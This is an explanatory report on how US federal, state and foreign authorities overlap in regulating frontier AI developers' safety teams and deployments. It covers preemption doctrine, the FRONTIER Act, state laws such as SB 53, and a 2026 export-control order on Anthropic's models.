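# Overlapping government authority over AI developers' safety teams and deployments

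## Which governments can instruct an AI developer, and about what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws identify these companies by how much computing power they use in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The main thresholds are 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the European Union, according to a legal guide for laboratory staff by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

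A large AI developer rarely answers to only one government. It has its headquarters in one country, sells in many others, and often has government departments as customers. Overlap exists when two or more authorities may lawfully instruct the same developer on the same matter, whether they are two countries, a national government and one of its states, or two agencies of the same national government. Most overlaps take up the developer's time and add paperwork, but a few leave it with no lawful course of action.

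### The safety function and deployment

A developer's safety function is the people and procedures that test models for danger, set safeguards, handle incidents and advise on release. Its work usually starts from a published policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, at which the company has promised extra protection. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with a published policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

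Staff then test new models against the thresholds, and serious testing requires more access than an ordinary user has. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act, evaluators should have at least twenty business days with a model before release. Where appropriate, they should also see its internal calculations and a version with few safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second International AI Safety Report that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal duties.

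Deployment means making a model available for use, inside the company or to customers, and deciding who may use it and how. The definition includes internal use because a developer's own engineers may work with a powerful model before any customer does.

A government can intervene at eight points. It can set conditions on training, ask how the company uses a model internally, and require testing or do its own. It can make demands about the number of risk staff, their resources, and whom they may speak to. It can attach conditions to release and restrict customer access. Once a model is in use, it can require reports and repairs during an incident and, as a last resort, order the model's withdrawal.

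Training compute determines which companies most of these rules cover, even where the duties apply after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) regards this as a growing weakness, because developers now make finished models more capable by letting them compute for longer or connecting them to tools, and compute thresholds count neither. He also discusses cloud providers as a point of control. A government that cannot easily reach a developer may be able to reach the company that rents it computers.

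### Whose rules reach the company

Lawyers divide a state's power over a company into the power to make rules, the power to decide cases and the power to enforce. With a duty to report accidents, for example, a legislature makes the rule when it sets the deadline, a court decides the case when it finds the developer late, and an official enforces the rule when he collects the fine. The distinction matters because each power needs its own kind of link to the state, as Oxman (2007) explains in *Jurisdiction of States*. A country may sometimes make rules for conduct abroad, but it may not send agents to perform a governmental act in another country without that country's consent. So a government can have the right to regulate a foreign developer but, in practice, depend on the developer's local staff, money or customers to enforce its rules.

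The clearest basis for a state's authority to make rules is territory. A state can regulate the people, property and activities within its borders, including a developer's offices, data centres and employees. It can also regulate its own companies abroad, on the basis of nationality. Legal systems differ on what determines a company's nationality. Some use the place of incorporation, others use the company's seat, and for some purposes a state may consider who controls the company. As a result, two governments can both claim the same developer as their own.

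Under the effects ground, a state regulates conduct abroad that has consequences at home. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an online casebook, gives the American version of the rule, which requires a "substantial effect" within the territory. Oxman traces the idea to the *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. There is little dispute today about applying the rule to such physical damage. Most of the controversy concerns economic effects and information, because one act can affect many countries. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at American users. An AI model that answers questions over the internet raises the same difficulty wherever people can use it.

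Market access is better understood as a practical use of territorial and effects jurisdiction than as a separate basis for jurisdiction. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) does not include it among the five recognised bases. A government makes compliance a condition of selling inside its borders, as the EU does for AI models. Merger control shows how powerful such a condition can be. According to Oxman, a major merger that significantly affects both the American and European markets will probably face scrutiny from both, and either may object.

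International law offers little basis for choosing between such claims. Under the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of the subject, which Ryngaert (2021) reviews in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Several states can meet that test at once. The 1987 edition also treated an unreasonable claim of jurisdiction as a breach of customary international law, but the 2018 edition keeps reasonableness only as a guide for American courts interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that state practice is too thin to support the older view, but argues that general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention still set some limit. When the competing claims come from two agencies of one government, international law is rarely relevant, and the country's own law determines which of them may act.

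### What follows from refusal

A government's instructions to a developer differ most in what happens if the developer declines.

A statute binds everyone it covers, and those who don't comply face a penalty. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including when the developer fails to follow its own safety framework.

An order requires a particular company or group of companies to do something, under a power that a statute has given an agency. A company that refuses faces the penalty in that statute, but it can ask a court to decide whether the agency has the power. The US government used one such power, under export-control law, in June 2026. A presidential executive order, by contrast, mainly directs the government's own agencies. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier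 models before release. Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in May, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the administration lacked authority to make such vetting compulsory. A Just Security analysis of the signed order likewise concluded that a permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

A company that refuses to comply with a licence condition loses its licence, and operating without one is an offence. The United States has no general licence for frontier models. Illinois will have the closest equivalent. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model there, and operating without one will carry a penalty of $1,000 a day. However, the developer will not need an official to judge the model safe.

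A procurement term is a condition of selling to the government. A developer that refuses it loses business, and the loss can be severe when the customer also writes the rules. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes two versions. An agency can require bidders to participate in the model review, or it can score participants higher, which changes behavior before anyone announces a mandate. A developer with no government contract may also face these terms through a customer that has one. The paper cites FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, which began as guidance, became a practical necessity for suppliers and was later written into statute. It is uncertain whether model review will follow the same path, but the government has already acted against one developer after a contract disagreement. It designated Anthropic a supply chain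 risk and told all agencies to stop using its technology. By June 2026 a court had temporarily blocked both measures.

An informal request carries no legal penalty. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and limit early access to a smaller group. The pressure to comply comes from not knowing what would follow a refusal. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) defended a written voluntary process for this reason, since the alternative was access through back channels on terms that officials set case by case. The written process has so far done little to reduce this uncertainty. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called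 it voluntary in name only. That may well be right, given the government's buying power, but outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the framework.

Voluntary promises can also become binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of a 3 December meeting with six companies that had signed its AI accord. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor overseeing the safety of its models by 31 December, and the companies will aim for a board committee review of compliance by 31 January 2027. No statute requires these steps, but a developer's published framework is binding in California, so a company that copied the auditor promise into its framework could presumably be fined for breaking it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) similarly warns clients to check that their voluntary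 commitments agree with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The table applies these forms to a developer headquartered in the United States, as of December 2026. The state and EU entries come mostly from METR and the customer entries from Tillipman. The entries on bills in Congress come from Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier safety requirements. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

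| Point of intervention | US federal government | US states | Host government (the EU as example) | Government as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No reporting duty since the repeal of an earlier executive order | Compute threshold brings the developer under the law | Compute threshold brings the developer under the law | Limits on training with government data |
| Internal use | Internal controls under the accord (voluntary) | Quarterly risk summaries (California) | AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions | Terms for tools used in government work |
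| Testing | CAISI agreements; up to 30 days' access under the 2026 order (both voluntary) | Published summaries of risk assessments; yearly procedural audit from 2028 (Illinois) | Evaluations, with outside evaluators for many models | Review as a bidding requirement or advantage |
| Staffing | Internal team under the accord (voluntary); export controls on foreign staff's access | Whistleblower protection; anonymous internal reporting | Adequate resources and independence for risk staff | Duties to cooperate with audits |
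| Release | Informal requests to delay or stagger | Public report at or before release | Report to the regulator before sale | Eligibility for contracts |
| Customer access | Export controls on foreign users; a say in choosing early partners (voluntary) | No specific duty in METR's guide | Conditions on local sale | Terms passed down to subcontractors |
| Incident response | Sharing of software flaws (voluntary) | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports within 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Incident-reporting clauses |
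| Withdrawal | Bills on compulsory suspension, not yet law | Daily penalty for operating without a filing (Illinois, from 2027) | Closing the market to a model | Ending contracts; telling agencies to stop use |

### How instructions overlap

Many rows have entries in every column, and the entries can relate to each other in four ways. The examples below use two invented countries, A and B.

Some duties are cumulative. Country A requires a yearly outside audit, and Country B requires an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers. The developer does both, and the tasks conflict only over people's time.

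Sometimes following the stricter rule satisfies both authorities. If Country A requires ten working days of outside testing before release and Country B requires twenty, the developer can comply with both by allowing twenty. This works only while both regulators accept the same testers and the same tests. If Country A accepts only evaluators it has accredited, the developer must run two rounds of testing, one for each country.

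Other rules require much the same thing by different deadlines or on different forms. Country A requires a short notice within 72 hours of an accident, and Country B requires a full analysis on its own template within fifteen days. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found similar variation in the reporting deadlines of real frontier rules. The developer can work to the earliest deadline, but it also has to track what triggers each one. The EU Code calls for a report within five days if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stolen. California's duty covers unauthorized access to weights only where it leads to death or injury, so the same theft could be reportable under the EU Code but not in California.

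A developer faces a true conflict if Country A orders it to preserve a set of user conversations for a criminal inquiry while Country B orders it to erase them to protect its residents' privacy. Lexplug's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* summarises a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling that a true conflict exists only where a company cannot comply with both laws. The case concerned London reinsurers accused of conspiring to affect the American insurance market. They did not claim that British law required the conduct American law forbade, so they could have obeyed both laws by refraining from it.

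Under that test, there is no true conflict when Country A bans a model and Country B merely permits it, because the developer can obey both countries' laws by keeping the model off the market. The developer may still lose a great deal of lawful business in Country B, and Country B loses the benefit of its own policy. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the majority had given too little weight to Britain's interest in regulating its own industry.

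Conflicting legal demands are harder to resolve when one of them is secret. Suppose Country A's security agency learns that a model has broken into the control software of a power grid, and orders the developer to tell nobody. Country B requires developers to report any such break-in within five days. If Country B's rule has no exception for state secrets, the developer cannot obey both governments. Country B's regulator does not know about the conflict, so it cannot extend the deadline, accept a redacted report or call its counterpart in Country A. It sees only that the report is late, and the developer may not be free to explain why. Much depends on whether the order lets the developer disclose that the order exists.

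The American review framework could produce something close to this. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that nobody outside the process could tell whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

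## The United States government and the states

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law override conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. No higher law settles conflicts between two countries' orders to a developer in this way. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so there has been little federal law to preempt state rules. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, and the federal government has mostly tried to discourage such rules by means other than preemption.

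### When federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state rules it displaces, and any dispute is about the statute's wording. The federal law on medical devices, for instance, displaces state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court interpreted that clause to allow state claims that enforce the same duty as the federal rule.

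Under conflict preemption, a federal statute can override state law without a clause saying so. One ground is impossibility, which means that a company cannot obey both laws. This is close to the test for a true conflict between two countries' laws, and courts apply it strictly. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules defined the maturity of Florida avocados by picking date, size and weight, while California required a minimum oil content. California turned away some Florida fruit, but growers could meet both standards by picking later, so the Supreme Court found no impossibility. By that standard, a developer could almost never claim that it was impossible to comply with both federal and state requirements for safety audits or incident reports.

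The other form is obstacle preemption, where a company could obey both laws but the state law would interfere with a goal of Congress or a federal agency. A federal safety standard of the 1980s let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint because the regulator wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar suit over seat belts because the carmaker's freedom to choose was not an important federal aim in that case. Obstacle claims are hard to predict because the outcome depends on how a judge interprets the federal purpose.

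An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, and a president needs authority from one of them to bind the states. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international judgment did not bind Texas. An order has the force of law when a statute delegates the necessary power, but no statute gives the president power over state AI laws.

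### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Every developer above its computing threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. That office also receives incident reports, and the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

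SB 53 contains a limited form of deemed compliance, in which one authority accepts compliance with another's rule as satisfying its own. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does so. Failing to meet the federal standard then also violates California law. The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer with a federally approved safety framework would still need a framework that meets SB 53.

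New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, so the two laws require much the same framework and transparency report. New York also requires a filing that identifies a large developer's owners, and it gives oversight to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

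Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. It passed shortly before the first major federal bill of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Besides the filing requirement that begins on 1 January 2027, it requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028. METR's guide describes the audit as procedural, so it presumably checks whether developers follow their own safety procedures, not whether those procedures are good enough.

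A developer can meet most of these duties with one framework and one set of tests. Illinois's audit is the main duty that the other two states don't impose, so it is a useful test of the federal proposals.

### Federal pressure without a statute

In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was in that summer's budget bill until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. President Trump nevertheless declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

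Executive Order 14365 followed on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. A state whose AI rules count as "onerous" also loses access to part of the funding in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Neither measure preempts state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid on some existing ground, and a state that loses broadband money keeps its law. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days of the order that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

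The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, which can invalidate a law even where Congress has not legislated. This argument looks weak against laws on frontier AI. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A law requiring safety reports from companies that do business in California seems no more vulnerable, unless a judge finds that it discriminates against out-of-state companies.

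The federal government put pressure on Utah before any lawsuit. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter, which had no legal force, saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a seat in that Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

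On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework did not change state law.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier safety. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, so the case did not settle whether the state had to change it. The governor signed the new version, built around notices to the people affected, on 14 May, and EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department's intervention does not fully explain the change, since Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act once amid complaints from business.

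The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has tried a preemption argument. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That principle is nearly a truism. The FTC still needs to show a conflict, and a policy statement cannot create one because it binds neither courts nor states. EPIC objected that the agency has no power to preempt state law. This is slightly overstated, since a valid federal regulation can preempt state law, but the FTC has proposed no regulation here. A theory based on deception is also unlikely to succeed against frontier laws, because SB 53 requires companies to publish risk information and penalises them for false statements.

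At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The main attempt at a statute began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, the draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI systems, but states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months, and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. These federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in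 Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze in court against state measures generally.

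Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill because it leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a company's duties increase with its size.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties | When they begin |
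|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports | Transparency reports at once; the government has 180 days to set up incident reporting |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration | One year after enactment |
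| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Assessment at least every six months by a licensed verifier | One year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence |

The compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines that standard as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, and the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

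Under the preemption clause, Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The clause would have preempted the safety plan and incident reports in Utah's HB 286, but not its child protection plan for popular chatbots.

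The bill does not define "new". If it means adopted after the federal act, the three existing state laws remain in force and the bill preempts only later ones. If it means additional to federal duties, a state may keep a rule that copies the federal one, much as state claims that matched federal requirements survived in *Medtronic*, but not a rule that goes further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause targets statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which supports the second reading. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them also supports it. A court would probably adopt the second reading, but judges start from the text, and a summary from a sponsor's office is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant.

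The three areas also differ in scope. The first two depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk", which is tied to frontier models. The third covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model, and anyone who builds one counts as a developer. So a state might lose the power to require a company that builds a hospital's diagnostic model to report failures, even though the federal reporting duty would never apply to that company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, makes a similar complaint about laws that protect patients and consumers.

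The clause is oddly narrow in another respect. Section 9(b) covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, so the bill would expressly stop a state from requiring developers to disclose their security measures, but not from requiring them to encrypt their model weights. A developer could still argue obstacle preemption against an encryption law, though the outcome would be uncertain, as is usual with such arguments.

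A more immediate problem is that preemption would begin on the day the bill became law and never expire, but the federal framework and audit duties would start a year later. During that year, no government could compel a developer to publish a safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for licensed verifiers to take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill, but in a statement in the archive Capitol Releases it asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors seem to have little to lose by agreeing to this.

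States would keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. If the US attorney general brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. California could no longer write its own rules in these areas, but it could enforce the federal ones, even against a developer that the federal government preferred not to pursue.

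### The floor proposed in November

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces section 9(b) with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted, as Broadband Breakfast explains in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original clause bars states from exceeding the federal rule in the three areas it covers.

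Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. According to the same account, Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the original bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so either version will need to be introduced in the next Congress. Jung wrote in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise, and that remains true after the election. Most bills need sixty votes to pass the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. Trump would also have to sign any bill, and he has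 asked for one federal standard, which a floor does not provide.

At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The third speaker, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

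### Illinois's audit under each version

If the bill as introduced became law on 1 March 2027, Illinois's audit requirement would end that day on the more likely reading of "new", before any audit was due. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal act. The gap in auditing would therefore last perhaps a few months, and the federal audit would be much like the one Illinois had planned. The very largest companies would later also face the tougher six-monthly assessments. If the first verifier were licensed on 1 January 2028, those companies would have until the start of 2029 to hire a verifier.

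If "new" is read the other way, Illinois's audit duty stands because the state enacted it before the federal law. A developer would need both audits and could try to have one firm do both. Illinois could not tighten its rule afterwards, because the tighter version would count as new.

Under the November floor, the Illinois audit requirement remains in force if it is more protective than the federal one. If the final text compares duties in force, the Illinois requirement is plainly more protective until the federal duty begins, because there would otherwise be no compulsory audit. Once both apply, the comparison becomes harder because each law could be stricter in different respects. Illinois might cover a company that falls below the federal spending threshold, while the federal act bans financial ties between auditor and developer and requires publication of a redacted report. If a court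 compares the laws as wholes, one prevails entirely, but if it compares them provision by provision, the developer has to follow the stricter parts of each.

Neither the bill as introduced nor the published account of the floor names anyone to make this comparison, so the courts would make it by default. A developer could ask a federal judge to stop Illinois from enforcing its audit duty, or refuse the audit and raise preemption as a defence when the state sued. Appeals could take years in either case, and a cautious company would probably pay for both audits while it waited.

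Existing federal law offers two ways to decide whether a state rule stays in force. The federal health privacy rules set a minimum that states can exceed, and they list criteria for judging whether a particular state provision is "more stringent." Under the law on transporting hazardous materials, a company or a state can ask the Department of Transportation to decide whether federal law displaces a particular rule, and a court can review the decision. Trahan's bill could use both approaches. Giving the decision to the Under Secretary would be quicker than litigation, but an administration hostile to state AI laws would then decide which of them stay in force.

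### The case for one rule and the case for the states

A developer trains and tests one model for the whole country. It cannot test more thoroughly for users in Illinois than for users in Texas, so the strictest state ends up setting the rule for people who never elected its legislators. Schruers adds that states define AI products differently and sometimes make conflicting demands, such as requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He expects smaller businesses to suffer most and some services to withdraw from difficult states.

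But his examples come mostly from outside frontier safety. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mainly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions and covers all state AI laws, while the FRONTIER Act would remove only three kinds of duty. Small businesses also bear little of the burden of SB 53, because its heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The argument for uniformity will be stronger if more states write frontier laws with different tests and auditors, and Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress.

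Fiefia, who defends the states' role, argues that they acted because Congress did not, and that their laws give federal lawmakers examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument, since its computing threshold, published frameworks and transparency reports closely resemble those in SB 53. State authority also provides a backup if a federal office lacks the staff or the will to act. At the December debate, Fiefia objected that three years of preemption "is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies to the June draft's temporary freeze, and more strongly to the bill as introduced, which sets no end date for preemption.

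A frontier safety rule has effects beyond the state that passes it, whereas the usual defence of state experiments assumes that other states can watch from a distance. States also lack classified information that they may need to judge weapons or cyber risks fully, and fifty audit regimes would compete for a small number of qualified auditors. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, although his Utah bill applied to the same developers as the federal one. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supported the federal bill as imperfect but capable of passing.

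For now the states have the stronger argument, because the alternative to their laws is a set of voluntary federal arrangements. Once a federal regulator is licensing verifiers and collecting penalties, a second audit of the same framework would add little, and the case for a single national audit would be strong. Similarly, Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with direct contradictions. But the industry would have little reason to support a federal minimum that states could exceed, since developers would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements.

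### The Agreement State programme

The Atomic Energy Act offers a way to divide authority that neither version of the bill uses. The federal government has almost all the authority over nuclear safety, so a state generally cannot regulate radiation hazards from nuclear materials on its own authority. In 1959 Congress added section 274, which lets the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, hand over defined parts of that work to a state by agreement. About forty states have signed such agreements.

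The governor first certifies that the state has an adequate programme for protecting the public and wants to take over. If the Commission examines the programme and finds it adequate and compatible with its own, it publishes the proposed agreement for comment and then signs. The Commission then gives up its authority over the materials in the agreement, such as the radioactive sources in hospitals and industrial gauges. The state issues the licences and inspects the users, so a hospital does not need two licences for the same source. The Commission keeps authority over nuclear power plants, imports and exports, and quantities of nuclear material large enough to sustain a chain reaction. It continues to review each state's programme and can suspend or end an agreement if the state fails to protect the public.

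The programme also specifies in advance who decides whether a state rule is acceptable. The Commission sorts its regulations by how closely states must follow them. Basic radiation limits, and rules that affect movement between states, must be essentially identical everywhere. On many other matters, a state must meet the same objective but may be stricter. A licence holder can find out which kind of rule it faces without going to court.

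If this approach were applied to frontier AI, the Under Secretary could find Illinois's audit programme adequate and let it replace the federal compliance audit for certain developers. The federal government would still conduct assessments that depend on classified information. Definitions and incident forms would have to be the same nationwide, but states could set stricter rules on matters such as auditors' independence.

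Assigning inspections to states is harder for AI than for nuclear materials. A hospital's radioactive source is in one state, which is the obvious one to inspect it, but a model runs wherever people use it, so several states could claim the same audit. Congress would have to assign each developer to a single state, perhaps the one where it has its headquarters, and require the other states to accept that state's audit results. For many of the largest developers, that state would be California, which does not yet require an outside audit.

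## Federal agencies acting on the same developer

Congress has not put any federal agency in charge of frontier AI. An agency that wants something from a developer must use a power Congress created for another purpose, and can usually do so without asking the other agencies. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, can exclude risky suppliers from its contracts under two statutes. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in most consumer businesses. The intelligence agencies are mainly customers, but the Director of National Intelligence can exclude a supplier from their contracts, and the head of the NSA decides which models enter the voluntary federal review.

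In 2026, federal agencies used several of these powers on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon excluded the company in March, the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June, and the FTC demanded documents from it in October. The agencies had different complaints, and no law required them to agree on what the company should do.

### The export-control order of June 2026

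Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company said the letter did not give specific details of the national-security concern.

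Lutnick's Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls, normally restricts a technology by publishing a rule. With an "is informed" letter, it privately tells a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, effective immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no previous case in which the government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

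Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, making its stated legal basis public. Commerce cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It was an odd choice because the order also covered people with no connection to those countries or to intelligence work, such as a Canadian accountant, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared. The second is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This fits the government's concern better, but Commerce still had to show that giving someone access to a model amounts to exporting it.

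The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers by midnight, while keeping its other models running, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that customers register with an email address and are not asked for their citizenship. They can disguise their location with ordinary software, and a block by location would still miss a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. Violations of export law can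 bring criminal penalties, so guessing users' nationality would have been risky.

The company's customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig warned that a business might itself make a deemed export if its foreign staff could use a controlled model through internal software. A bank with a coding tool built on Fable 5, for example, would have needed to know the nationality of every programmer who used the tool.

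On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CNA reported. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

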